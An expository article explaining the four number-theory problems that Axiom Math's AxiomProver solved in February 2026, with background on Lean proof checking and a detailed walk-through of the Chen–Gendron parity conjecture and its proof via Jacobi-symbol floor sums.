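# The four problems AxiomProver solved in February 2026 and their proofs

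## The four problems and the background needed to follow them

In the first days of February 2026, mathematicians at the company Axiom Math posted four papers on arXiv, the server where researchers share papers before journals publish them. Each paper answers one question in or near number theory, the study of whole numbers, and the company's AI system, AxiomProver, found each proof. The mathematicians present all four as test cases for the system. Other people soon saw the papers as a group. Nguyễn (2026) opened a discussion among users of the proof language Lean, titled *AxiomProver solves an open problem*, in which David Michael Roberts counted four papers that mention AxiomProver.

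The Chen–Gendron conjecture comes from geometry, where Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron study k-differentials, objects on a surface that locally look like a function times the k-th power of dz. Some k-differentials have a spin parity, an even-or-odd label that stays the same when the surface changes shape. To work out the label on the simplest surfaces, they needed to know whether a certain count of pairs of whole numbers is even or odd. In *Towards a classification of connected components of the strata of k-differentials*, Chen and Gendron (2021) guessed a rule from small cases and called it "an amusing conjecture in number theory". AxiomProver proved the rule for every odd k.

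Fel's conjecture is about sums. With coins worth 3 and 5 one can pay 0, 3, 5, 6 and every amount from 8 upwards, but never 1, 2, 4 or 7. Mathematicians call the payable amounts a numerical semigroup and the missing ones its gaps. Fel (2020), in *Genera of numerical semigroups and polynomial identities for degrees of syzygies*, studied an endless list of numbers K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on that algebra attaches to each semigroup, and conjectured a single formula that produces all of them from the coins and the gaps. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, prove the formula for every numerical semigroup and every K in the list. (The Chen who heads the author list of this paper, and of the papers on the two problems below, is Evan Chen of Axiom Math. The geometer Dawei Chen is the first author of the 2026 paper that proves the Chen–Gendron conjecture,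 written together with mathematicians at Axiom.)

The third problem concerns square-free numbers, which are not divisible by the square of any prime. A walk starts at a square-free number and appends one digit at a time, keeping each new number square-free, as in 5, 51, 519. Miller, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences*, asked whether such a walk can go on forever. A walk has to stop at a dead end, which is a square-free number where appending any of the ten digits gives a number that is not square-free. Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026), in *Dead Ends in Square-Free Digit Walks*, prove an exact formula for the proportion of positive integers that are dead ends, which is about 1.3 in a billion.

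The last problem is connected to the history of Fermat's Last Theorem. The Bernoulli numbers are the fractions B₂ = 1/6, B₄ = −1/30 and so on, which appear in formulas for sums of powers. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Kummer proved Fermat's theorem for every exponent p that is a regular prime, meaning an odd prime that divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃. A prime p is partially regular if it divides none of the numerators with index up to roughly the square root of p. *Almost All Primes Are Partially Regular* (Chen, Cummins and colleagues, 2026) proves that almost all primes meet this weaker condition.

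The four problems differed in how open they were. The first two had been published conjectures for about five years. The third had in effect been answered in 1947, in a paper by Leon Mirsky that the authors heard of only after posting theirs. The fourth was not a known problem, and the authors framed it themselves. They believe the theorem is new but call the methods standard for specialists. Even five years as an open conjecture is fairly weak evidence of difficulty because, as Timothy Chow pointed out in Nguyễn's discussion, it is hard to judge a problem until many people have tried it.

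| Problem | Field | Who posed it, and when | State in January 2026 | arXiv number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen–Gendron conjecture | Number theory, for use in the geometry of surfaces | Chen and Gendron, January 2021 | Open; checked for odd k up to 21 | 2602.03722 |
| Fel's conjecture | Numerical semigroups, commutative algebra | Fel, December 2020 | Open in general; Fel had explicit formulas for K₀ to K₆ | 2602.03716 |
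| Density of dead ends | Elementary and analytic number theory | Miller and colleagues, October 2020, for the walks; Chen and colleagues, 2026, for the exact density | In effect settled in 1947, but forgotten | 2602.05095 |
| Partially regular primes | Analytic number theory | Chen and colleagues, February 2026 | Not yet posed | 2602.05090 |

### Axiom Math and AxiomProver

Axiom Math, a start-up in Palo Alto, California, builds AI systems to prove theorems. Its founding mathematician, the number theorist Ken Ono, is an author of all four papers. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the company announced in March 2026 that it had raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion, and by late May five journals had accepted papers based on its system's proofs.

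A researcher gives AxiomProver a problem in ordinary mathematical language. The system translates the problem into Lean, then writes a proof in Lean. Axiom states in *Proof of Concept* (2026), its post on the Fel result, that nobody gave hints or repaired the code once the run had started. Human authors then read the Lean code and wrote a conventional paper from it, so the proofs in the four papers are human retellings, sometimes quite distant from the Lean versions. Chen and colleagues remark that AxiomProver's own proofs about partially regular primes do not, at first glance, resemble the argument in their paper.

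The February problems are small compared with Axiom's later work, so a reader can follow each argument from beginning to end. In October 2026 the company released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the formal proof is about 43.1 million lines of Lean, which dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under the direction of the company's staff. The newest entry in Axiom's *Selected publications*, from December 2026, concerns a form of the Riemann hypothesis.

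### What it means for Lean to check a proof

Most proofs in journals are prose that persuades a trained reader, who fills in the steps the author left out. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, traces a stricter notion of proof to David Hilbert about a hundred years ago. In this sense, a proof is a list of statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones, as "B" follows from "A" and "A implies B". Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it.

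Lean is a language for writing proofs of this strict kind. Its underlying logic differs in detail from Hilbert's, but the principle is the same. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the whole proof if one step fails. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how clever the idea behind it was. A new proof can cite definitions and theorems from Mathlib, a large shared library written in Lean, so it doesn't have to start from bare axioms.

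The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement, the version of the theorem written in Lean, matches the intended theorem. For natural numbers in Lean, for example, a − b is 0 whenever b is larger than a, so 3 − 5 = 0, and a careless translation can turn a hard claim into a trivial or false one. Translation often goes wrong. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) reports that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, without extra help, scored 41.9% and 34.1% for correctness of meaning on a test of research-level mathematics. A person therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one, which is far less work than checking the proof because the statement is usually much shorter. They also have to check how much of the paper the Lean file covers. For the Chen–Gendron conjecture, it covers only part of the argument.

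### Remainders, parity, density and error terms

Two numbers are congruent modulo k when they leave the same remainder on division by k. Both 17 and 2 leave remainder 2 on division by 5, and mathematicians write this as 17 ≡ 2 (mod 5). Replacing a number in a sum or product with a congruent one doesn't change the remainder. Since 17 ≡ 2 and 8 ≡ 3 (mod 5), the product 17 × 8 leaves the same remainder as 2 × 3 = 6, which is 1. The product is 136 = 27 × 5 + 1, as expected. The numbers with a given remainder form a residue class, so there are five residue classes modulo 5.

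Division modulo k is not always possible. It depends on the greatest common divisor, or gcd, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For example, gcd(12, 18) = 6. One can divide by a modulo k exactly when gcd(a, k) = 1, that is, when a and k share no factor larger than 1. For example, the number 10n + 1, which is n with the digit 1 appended, is a multiple of 49 when 10n ≡ −1 (mod 49). Because 10 × 5 = 50 ≡ 1 (mod 49), multiplying by 5 undoes multiplying by 10, so n ≡ −5 ≡ 44 (mod 49). Exactly one residue class out of 49 works, and n = 44 gives 441 = 9 × 49. Dividing by 10 is impossible modulo 4, because 10 and 4 share the factor 2 and so no multiple of 10 leaves remainder 1. The primes 2 and 5 need separate treatment in the work on dead ends because they divide 10.

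The gcd also appears in the statements of the first two problems. Coins worth 4 and 6, whose gcd is 2, can never pay an odd amount, so infinitely many amounts are missing. The generators of a numerical semigroup must have gcd 1, which leaves only finitely many gaps. Chen and Gendron's rule involves a multiplier n, and they assume that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor greater than 1 with k. For k = 15, the only such n below 15 are 1, 7 and 13.

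The parity of a whole number is whether it is even or odd, or equivalently its remainder modulo 2. The floor of a number x, written ⌊x⌋, is the largest whole number not above x, so ⌊3.7⌋ = 3. Under the Chen–Gendron conjecture, the count in question has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. For k = 11 this floor is 3, so the count should be odd. Chen and Gendron list a count of 1 for the multiplier n = 2 and a count of 3 for n = 5. Both are odd, as expected, though the conjecture does not determine the size of the count.

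For k = 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17, the floor is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4. The pattern odd, odd, even, even repeats, so the floor is odd exactly when k leaves remainder 3 or 5 on division by 8. Parity questions can also become questions about signs. The product of N copies of −1 is +1 for even N and −1 for odd N, so we can find the parity of N from the sign of the product without computing N.

Density measures how common a property is. It is the limit, as X grows, of the share of numbers from 1 to X that have the property, if that limit exists. Even numbers have density 1/2. Of the first 10 positive integers, 7 are square-free; of the first 100, 61 are; and of the first 1,000, 608 are. The limit is 6/π², or about 0.6079. Removing the multiples of 4 leaves 3/4 of all numbers, removing the multiples of 9 leaves 8/9 of those, and removing the multiples of 25 leaves 24/25 of what remains. The share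 left is 3/4 × 8/9 × 24/25 = 0.64, and removing the multiples of the squares of larger primes lowers it to about 0.6079. Dead ends have density 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, or about one number in 760 million.

A set can be infinite and still have density zero. The squares make up 10% of the positive integers up to 100 but only 0.1% of those up to a million, and the share keeps falling. "Almost all" in mathematics means that the exceptions have density zero, so there can still be infinitely many of them. For statements about almost all primes, density has to be measured among the primes alone, because the primes themselves have density zero among the positive integers. There are roughly X/log X primes up to X, where log is the natural logarithm, so a set of exceptional primes is negligible only if the number of them up to X grows more slowly than X/log X.

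The notation O(...) describes how large an error can be. An error of O(1) stays below some fixed number however large X becomes. For example, 20 numbers up to 1,000 leave remainder 44 on division by 49, and 1,000/49 is about 20.4. Up to 10,000 there are 204 such numbers, and 10,000/49 is about 204.1. In general, a residue class modulo M has X/M + O(1) members up to X.

More generally, O(f(X)) stands for an error of at most some constant times f(X), once X is large enough. In the theorem of Chen and colleagues, the number of dead ends up to X is cX + O(X/√(log X)), where c is the density. The error may grow without limit, but when divided by X it is at most a constant times 1/√(log X), which tends to zero, so the density exists and equals c. The convergence is very slow, since √(log X) is about 3.7 when X is a million and about 15 when X is 10¹⁰⁰. The notation also doesn't specify the constant,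 so the formula gives the limit but need not give a good estimate for any particular X.

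## The Chen–Gendron conjecture: a counting question from the geometry of surfaces

The count of pairs in the Chen–Gendron conjecture comes from the spin parity of k-differentials on the sphere and the torus, for odd k.

### Surfaces and k-differentials

A Riemann surface is a surface on which every small patch has a complex coordinate z. Where two patches overlap, each coordinate is a complex-differentiable function of the other, so calculus with complex numbers works on the whole surface. The surfaces here are closed (finite and without edges). The genus g of a surface is its number of handles. The sphere has genus 0 and the torus, the surface of a doughnut, has genus 1. One can think of the sphere as the complex plane with an extra point, infinity.

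In each coordinate a k-differential looks like f(z)(dz)ᵏ. If f behaves like zᵐ near a point, the k-differential has order m there, with a zero if m is positive and a pole if m is negative. The orders do not depend on the choice of coordinate, and their sum is always k(2g − 2). For example, dz on the sphere, with k = 1, has no zeros or poles in the plane. Near infinity, in the coordinate w = 1/z, it becomes −dw/w², which has a pole of order 2. The sum is therefore −2, which matches the formula for g = 0. On a torus, where g = 1, dz has no zeros or poles, and the sum is 0.

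A k-differential also makes the surface flat except at its zeros and poles. Near any other point, the k-differential can be written as (du)ᵏ in a suitable coordinate u. Two such coordinates differ by a shift and a turn through a multiple of 360°/k, so they give the same lengths and angles, and the surface is like a paper model made from flat pieces. A zero or pole of order m greater than −k is the tip of a cone with total angle 360° × (m + k)/k, while poles of order −k or lower are infinitely far away.

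The Platonic solids are examples, as *Platonic solids and high genus covers of lattice surfaces* (2018) explains. Three right angles meet at each corner of a cube, which makes 270°, or three quarters of a full turn. With k = 4, this is a point of order −1. The cube has eight corners, so the orders add up to −8 = 4 × (0 − 2).

### Strata and their pieces

For a given k, genus and list of orders, the k-differentials with exactly these orders form a space called a stratum. Moving through a stratum changes the shape of the surface gradually, without zeros or poles merging or splitting. A basic question is whether a stratum is in one piece, so that every k-differential in it can be deformed into every other.

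On the sphere the answer is always yes, because the positions of the zeros and poles determine the k-differential up to a constant factor, and points on a sphere can move around one another freely. On surfaces of higher genus the positions have to satisfy extra conditions, and a stratum can split into separate pieces, called components. For k = 1 and genus 3, the differentials with a single zero of order 4 form two components. In the hyperelliptic component, the surfaces are double covers of the sphere, with a symmetry that swaps the two sheets and fixes the zero. The other component contains the rest.

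Proving that no path joins two k-differentials requires an invariant, a quantity that stays the same under every deformation. Two k-differentials with different values lie in different components, but some other obstacle may still separate k-differentials with the same value. Chen and Yu (2026), in *An algebro-geometric perspective on the topology of moduli spaces of differentials*, describe the difficult part of a classification as showing that no hidden invariant remains.

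### Spin parity when k = 1

Let ω be a 1-differential whose orders are all even. Its spin parity is defined using the functions on the surface that meet three conditions. Where ω has a zero of order 2m, the function may have a pole of order at most m. Where ω has a pole of order 2m, the function must have a zero of order at least m. The function can have no other poles. Sums and constant multiples of such functions meet the same conditions, so the functions form a vector space. The spin parity of ω is the parity of that space's dimension.

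On a torus, dz has no zeros or poles, so there are no orders to halve. The only functions without poles are the constants, so the dimension is 1 and the parity is odd. On the sphere, dz has order −2 at infinity, which halves to −1, so a function must have no poles and vanish at infinity. Only the zero function satisfies both conditions, so the dimension is 0 and the parity is even.

Michael Atiyah and David Mumford showed in 1971 that this parity is an invariant. The dimension can jump during a deformation, but only by an even number. Kontsevich and Zorich, in *Connected components of the moduli spaces of Abelian differentials with prescribed singularities*, also describe the parity using winding numbers, which makes the invariance easier to see. When k = 1, the flat coordinates differ only by shifts, so "horizontal" means the same thing everywhere on the surface. Along a closed loop, the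 direction of travel makes a whole number of turns relative to the horizontal, and this number is called the index of the loop. Pushing a loop across a zero of order m changes its index by m, so if all orders are even, the parity of the index doesn't change.

The spin parity can be computed from g pairs of loops (αᵢ, βᵢ), where the two loops in a pair cross once and loops from different pairs do not cross. It equals the Arf invariant, which is the sum of (ind αᵢ + 1)(ind βᵢ + 1) over all pairs, modulo 2. A gradual deformation carries the loops along with the surface, and their indices stay the same because whole numbers cannot change gradually, so the parity stays the same too. On a flat torus, a pair of straight loops of index 0 gives 1 × 1 = 1, so the parity is again odd.

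### Spin parity for larger k

For k above 1, the flat pieces may also be rotated relative to one another, so there may be no common horizontal direction. A larger surface, the canonical cyclic cover, solves this problem. Near an ordinary point, a k-differential ξ has k different k-th roots, each a 1-differential. Each point of the cover is a point of the original surface together with a choice of root there. On the cover, the roots fit together into one 1-differential, written ω̂. *Strata of k-differentials* (2016) shows that the cover is connected exactly when ξ is primitive, meaning that it is not a power of a differential with smaller k.

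Each point where ξ has order m has r = gcd(m, k) points above it in the cover, and ω̂ has order (m + k)/r − 1 at each of them. If all the orders of ω̂ are even, the spin parity of ξ is defined as that of ω̂. For odd k, the orders of ω̂ are all even exactly when the orders of ξ are all even.

Two cases with k = 3 on the sphere show how the parity can vary. In the first, the orders are (−2, −2, −2), which sum to −6 = 3 × (0 − 2). Each of the three points is a cone of angle 120°, and gluing two equilateral triangles together along all three edges makes such a surface. Above each corner lies a single point, where ω̂ has order (−2 + 3)/1 − 1 = 0. So ω̂ has no zeros or poles, and its orders sum to 0, which means the cover is a torus. Three copies of the double triangle form this torus as a regular hexagon with opposite sides glued, and the parity is odd.

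For orders (−2, −4), an example is (dz)³/z², which has order −2 at 0 and −4 at infinity. Substituting z = t³ gives dz = 3t² dt, so (dz)³/z² = 27t⁶(dt)³/t⁶ = (3 dt)³. The cover is a sphere with coordinate t, on which ω̂ = 3 dt, and the parity is even.

In these cases one can recognise the cover immediately. In general its genus grows with k, and it is already 9 for the cube, where k = 4.

### Which strata had been classified

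Kontsevich and Zorich settled the case k = 1 without poles in 2003 and found that a stratum has at most three components. Corentin Boissy extended the classification to strata with poles in 2015. For k = 2, Erwan Lanneau classified the strata of finite area in 2008. A few of these, in genus 3 and 4, have two components that hyperelliptic symmetry and spin parity don't distinguish. Dawei Chen and Martin Möller found a finer algebraic invariant that does in 2014. Chen and Gendron completed the case k = 2 in their 2021 paper, which *Documenta Mathematica* published in 2022.

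The same paper extended spin parity to every k. When k is even, all primitive k-differentials in a stratum have the same parity, so parity cannot distinguish between them. Lanneau had proved this for k = 2 in *Parity of the spin structure defined by a quadratic differential*. But for odd k ≥ 3 and genus at least 2, Chen and Gendron showed that every stratum with even orders contains primitive k-differentials of both parities, except the stratum with k = 3, genus 2 and a single zero of order 6.

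The components for k of 3 or more were still mostly unknown when AxiomProver proved the conjecture, and Chen and Yu had listed their classification as an open problem in January 2026. Apisa and Aygun (2026) posted a complete classification in April, in *Components of strata of k-differentials and their orbit closures*. For k above 3 and genus at least 2, a stratum has one component of primitive, non-hyperelliptic k-differentials, unless k is odd and all orders are even, in which case it has two, distinguished by an Arf invariant. For k = 3, there are some additional, previously unknown components in genus 3. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-asphericity of strata of genus-one differentials and stability spaces*, now describe the components as classified in all cases.

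The Chen–Gendron conjecture could not give that classification by itself. In genus 0 and 1 the components were already known for every k, but their parities were not. These parities are useful because they add. When k is odd and the orders are even, joining two k-differentials at a zero or pole and smoothing the joint gives a k-differential whose parity is the sum of the two. Surfaces of low genus can therefore serve as building blocks.

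### From the cover to a count

Chen and Gendron used this additivity to simplify the problem. A sphere with many zeros and poles can be assembled from spheres with three. A torus with three or more can be assembled from a torus with two and a sphere, and they worked out the parity completely for the torus with two. This left only spheres with three singular points, of orders 2m₁, 2m₂, 2m₃, where m₁ + m₂ + m₃ = −k. If one of the mᵢ is a multiple of k, the parity is even. If an mᵢ shares a smaller factor with k, an intermediate cover reduces the question to a smaller k. The hard case is when no mᵢ shares a factor with k.

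In that case the cover has genus (k − 1)/2, with exactly one point xᵢ above each of the three singular points. The halved orders of ω̂ are mᵢ + (k − 1)/2, and they sum to (k − 3)/2. The parity depends on the dimension of the space of functions that these halved orders allow.

The cover has a symmetry that multiplies the chosen root by a fixed k-th root of 1. The space has a basis of functions that the symmetry only multiplies by constants, so the symmetry permutes the zeros of each basis function, and likewise its poles. Adding the orders of such a function to the halved orders of ω̂ gives a collection of (k − 3)/2 points, counted with repetition, which the symmetry also maps to itself. The symmetry moves every point other than x₁, x₂ and x₃ around a cycle of k points, and the collection is too small to contain a whole cycle. So it consists of c₁ copies of x₁, c₂ of x₂ and c₃ of x₃, with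 c₁ + c₂ + c₃ = (k − 3)/2. Different basis functions give different triples, so the dimension is the number of triples that occur.

Chen and Gendron then gave a purely arithmetic criterion for which triples occur. Let b₁ = (k − 1)/2 − c₁ and b₂ = (k − 1)/2 − c₂. A triple occurs exactly when b₂ ≡ n·b₁ (mod k), where n is m₂ divided by m₁ modulo k. The requirement that the third number, c₃, be nonnegative becomes b₁ + b₂ ≥ (k + 1)/2.

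### The conjecture and the evidence for it

For odd k, let Nₖ(n) be the number of pairs (b₁, b₂) such that

- b₁ and b₂ lie between 1 and (k − 1)/2,
- b₁ + b₂ is at least (k + 1)/2, and
- b₂ ≡ n·b₁ (mod k).

The conjecture is that Nₖ(n) has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ whenever n and n + 1 are both coprime to k. Both conditions come from the geometry. n is coprime to k because m₂ is, and n + 1 is coprime to k because m₃ ≡ −m₁(n + 1) (mod k).

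For k = 5 the numbers b₁ and b₂ can only be 1 or 2, and their sum must be at least 3. The floor of 6/4 is 1, so the count should be odd.

| n | b₂ when b₁ = 1 | b₂ when b₁ = 2 | Pairs that count | N₅(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 (too large) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| 3 | 3 (too large) | 1 | (2, 1) | 1 |
| 4 (excluded) | 4 (too large) | 3 (too large) | none | 0 |

The case n = 4 is excluded because n + 1 = 5 shares a factor with k, and the rule fails there. Geometrically, n = 4 would make m₃ a multiple of 5, and the parity is even for such orders.

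Chen and Gendron also state the conjecture in an equivalent geometric form. If m₁, m₂ and m₃ share no factors with k, the number of triples (c₁, c₂, c₃) that occur has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋. In other words, the spin parity depends only on k, although the number of functions on the cover may well change with the orders.

Chen and Gendron proved the rule for n = 1 and every odd k. In that case b₁ and b₂ are equal, so the problem reduces to counting the whole numbers from (k + 1)/4 to (k − 1)/2. They also noticed that n and its reciprocal modulo k give the same count, because exchanging b₁ and b₂ turns one problem into the other. This left 32 cases for k up to 21, and the rule held in all of them. For k = 17 every count is 2 or 4, and for k = 19 every count is 1, 3 or 5. The pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the table doesn't show why it holds. Dawei Chen had discussed the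 question with the mathematician Dubi Kelmer before the 2021 paper appeared. It reached Axiom when Chen mentioned it to Ken Ono at the 2026 Joint Mathematics Meetings.

### What follows for k-differentials

Assuming the conjecture holds, Chen and Gendron had already derived the parity of every stratum in genus 0 and every component in genus 1. *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses AxiomProver's proof to remove that assumption. It also gives a shorter formula for the parity, using the Jacobi symbol (2/r). For odd r, this symbol is +1 if r leaves remainder 1 or 7 when divided by 8, and −1 if r leaves remainder 3 or 5.

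Let the orders be 2m₁, …, 2mₛ, let μ be the list m₁, …, mₛ, and let rᵢ = gcd(k, mᵢ). Let nₖ(μ) be the number of entries mᵢ for which (2/rᵢ) differs from (2/k). For odd k on the sphere, the spin parity is the parity of nₖ(μ).

In the two examples with k = 3, every rᵢ is 1. Since (2/3) = −1 and (2/1) = +1, every entry counts. The orders (−2, −2, −2) give n₃(μ) = 3, which is odd, and (−2, −4) give n₃(μ) = 2, which is even. These parities agree with the torus and the sphere found above. For k = 15 and orders (−2, −4, −24), the entries of μ are −1, −2 and −12, and the rᵢ are 1, 1 and 3. Since (2/15) and (2/1) are +1 but (2/3) is −1, only the last entry counts, and the parity is odd. The cover has genus 6, but we can compute its parity using only common factors and remainders modulo 8.

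In genus 1 a stratum can have several components, and each has a rotation number d. Along each loop that does not cut the torus in two, the direction of travel turns by a whole number of units of 360°/k, and d is the greatest common divisor of these numbers. For odd k, the spin parity of the component is the parity of nₖ(μ) + d + 1. For example, the stratum with k = 3, one zero of order 4 and one pole of order 4 has two components, with d = 1 and d = 2. Since n₃(μ) = 2, the first has even parity and the second has odd parity.

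These formulas also relate the parity on the cover to the Arf invariant that Apisa and Aygun use in their classification and compute from loops on the original surface. A sphere has no pairs of loops, so their invariant is 0 there. On a torus it equals d + 1 modulo 2. In both genera, the parity on the cover is therefore their invariant plus nₖ(μ), modulo 2. Since nₖ(μ) depends only on the orders, it is the same throughout a stratum, so either invariant can be used to tell components apart in genus 1, but the conjecture was needed to find the value on the cover.

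## How the Chen–Gendron conjecture was proved

The conjecture is that, for odd k, the number Nₖ(n) of admissible pairs (b₁, b₂) has the same parity as ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋, provided that neither n nor n + 1 shares a factor with k. The count varies irregularly with n, so finding a formula for it is probably unrealistic. AxiomProver proved the conjecture by writing Nₖ(n) as the difference of two sums of the same form, one for n + 1 and one for n, and then finding the parity of each sum from nineteenth-century results about Jacobi symbols.

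### The Jacobi symbol and three classical facts

The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36 leave remainders 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 when divided by 7. This means 2 is congruent to a square modulo 7, but 3 is not. For an odd prime p and a number a that is not a multiple of p, the Legendre symbol (a/p) is +1 if a is congruent to a square modulo p, and −1 if it isn't. So (2/7) = +1 and (3/7) = −1.

The Jacobi symbol (a/k) extends the Legendre symbol to every odd k that shares no factor with a. It is the product of the Legendre symbols for the prime factors of k, counting repeated factors each time they occur. For prime k the two symbols are equal, so *JacobiSymbol*, a function in Wolfram's mathematical software, computes both. For composite k, the symbol can be +1 even when a is not a square modulo k. For example, 2 is not a square modulo 15, but (2/15) = (2/3)(2/5) = (−1)(−1) = +1. The symbol depends only on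 the remainder of a modulo k.

The proof uses three facts about this symbol. Let m = (k − 1)/2, so that 1, 2, …, m are the positive whole numbers below k/2.

By the **Gauss–Schering counting rule**, (a/k) = (−1)^μ, where μ is the number of remainders larger than k/2 when a, 2a, …, ma are divided by k. For k = 11 and a = 3, the remainders are 3, 6, 9, 1 and 4. Two of them, 6 and 9, exceed 5.5, so (3/11) = +1. This agrees with the fact that 3 is a square modulo 11, since 5² = 25 ≡ 3 (mod 11).

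Gauss found the rule for prime k, where it has a short proof. Subtracting k from every remainder above k/2 gives m numbers between −m and m, of which μ are negative. If two of them had the same absolute value, k would divide a(i − j) or a(i + j) for two different numbers i and j between 1 and m. Since a shares no factor with k, k would then divide i − j or i + j, which is impossible because both are nonzero and smaller than k in absolute value. The absolute values are therefore 1, 2, …, m in some order. Multiplying the m numbers together gives aᵐ × m! ≡ (−1)^μ × m! (mod k), so aᵐ ≡ (−1)^μ. Euler had already shown that aᵐ is congruent to +1 when a is a square modulo a prime k and to −1 when it isn't. His result doesn't carry over to composite k, so the extension associated with Ernst Schering needs a separate argument.

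**Eisenstein's floor-sum formula.** If a is odd and positive, then (a/k) = (−1)^S, where S = ⌊a/k⌋ + ⌊2a/k⌋ + … + ⌊ma/k⌋. For k = 11 and a = 3, the floors are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, so S = 2, which again gives +1. The formula can fail for even a. With a = 2, all five floors are 0, which would give +1, but 2 is not a square modulo 11.

The symbol (2/k), which already appeared in the spin-parity formulas, is −1 exactly when k leaves remainder 3 or 5 on division by 8. Equivalently, (2/k) = (−1)^((k² − 1)/8). The exponent (k² − 1)/8 equals 1 + 2 + … + m = m(m + 1)/2, which is 15 for k = 11.

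The floor ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋ is odd for exactly the same remainders, 3 and 5, so it has the same parity as (k² − 1)/8. Therefore, if the conjecture is true, (−1) to the power Nₖ(n) equals (2/k).

### The count as a difference of two sums

For a positive whole number a, let

Fₖ(a) = ⌊(a + m)/k⌋ + ⌊(2a + m)/k⌋ + … + ⌊(ma + m)/k⌋.

This resembles Eisenstein's sum, but with m added before each division. Adding m rounds each quotient to the nearest whole number instead of rounding it down. When k = 11, 8/11 is closer to 1 than to 0, and ⌊(8 + 5)/11⌋ is 1. Ties can't occur because k is odd.

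The identity to prove is

Nₖ(n) = Fₖ(n + 1) − Fₖ(n).

Comparing the two sums term by term is enough. For each b from 1 to m, let q be the whole number nearest to nb/k. Then nb = qk + r, with r between −m and m. This b contributes q to Fₖ(n).

In Fₖ(n + 1), nb becomes nb + b = qk + r + b, so b now contributes q + ⌊(r + b + m)/k⌋. Since r + b + m is at least 1 and at most 3m, which is less than 2k, the floor is either 0 or 1. It is 1 exactly when r + b + m ≥ k, that is, when r + b ≥ (k + 1)/2.

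That inequality is one of the three conditions on a pair. If it holds, r must be positive, because b alone is at most (k − 1)/2. So r lies between 1 and m and is congruent to nb, which makes (b, r) an admissible pair. Conversely, suppose (b, b₂) is an admissible pair. Only one number between −m and m is congruent to nb, so b₂ must equal r, and the extra floor is 1. Each b therefore adds 1 to the difference if it belongs to an admissible pair and 0 otherwise. Summing over all b gives Nₖ(n).

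One can picture the identity using points with whole-number coordinates. The sum Fₖ(n) is the number of such points (x, y), with x from 1 to m and y at least 1, that lie on or below the line y = (nx + m)/k. Replacing n by n + 1 makes the line steeper, and Nₖ(n) is the number of these points between the two lines, including those on the upper one.

### The parity of each sum

If a shares no factor with k, then Fₖ(a) is even when a is odd, and has the same parity as (k² − 1)/8 when a is even.

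Fₖ(a) differs from Eisenstein's sum S only in that m is added to each ai before dividing by k. This raises the floor by 1 exactly when ai leaves a remainder larger than k/2. The number of such cases is the count μ in the Gauss–Schering rule, so Fₖ(a) = S + μ.

For odd a, both (−1)^S and (−1)^μ equal (a/k). Their product is (a/k)² = 1, so Fₖ(a) is even.

Eisenstein's formula does not apply directly when a is even, but it does apply to a + k, which is odd. Replacing a by a + k raises each ⌊ai/k⌋ by i, so the sum S grows by 1 + 2 + … + m = (k² − 1)/8. The symbol does not change, because a + k ≡ a (mod k). Eisenstein's formula for a + k therefore implies that S + (k² − 1)/8 is even when (a/k) = +1 and odd when (a/k) = −1. The same is true of μ, so S + μ has the same parity as (k² − 1)/8.

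In both cases the symbol (a/k) cancels, so all that matters is whether a is even or odd, not whether it is a square modulo k. This is why the final parity doesn't depend on n, although the individual steps do.

Because the symbol cancels, there is also a direct proof that never mentions it. For each i from 1 to m, write ai = kqᵢ + sᵢ, where qᵢ is the nearest whole number to ai/k and sᵢ lies between −m and m. Adding these equations gives

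a(1 + 2 + … + m) = k·Fₖ(a) + (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ).

Only parity matters, so one can drop the odd factor k and ignore the signs of the sᵢ. By the argument used for Gauss's rule, the absolute values of the sᵢ are 1, 2, …, m in some order, and their sum is (k² − 1)/8. So a(k² − 1)/8 has the same parity as Fₖ(a) + (k² − 1)/8. It follows that Fₖ(a) has the same parity as (a − 1)(k² − 1)/8, which is the claim for both odd and even a. This version works for both prime and composite k and needs none of the three classical facts.

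The conjecture now follows. One of n and n + 1 is odd and the other is even. The odd one gives an even sum, and the even one gives a sum with the parity of (k² − 1)/8. The difference between the two sums, Nₖ(n), therefore has the parity of (k² − 1)/8, which is also the parity of ⌊(k + 1)/4⌋.

### The case k = 11 and n = 2

Here m = 5, and an admissible pair must have a sum of at least 6. The table lists how much each b contributes to the two sums. It also gives the remainder of 2b modulo 11, which is the only possible b₂.

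| b | Remainder of 2b | ⌊(2b + 5)/11⌋ | ⌊(3b + 5)/11⌋ | Difference | Why the pair counts or fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 + 2 is below 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | (2, 4) counts, since 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 is above 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 is above 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 is above 5 |
| Sum | | 3 | 4 | 1 | |

So F₁₁(2) = 3, F₁₁(3) = 4 and N₁₁(2) = 1. This matches the predicted parity, since ⌊12/4⌋ = 3 is also odd.

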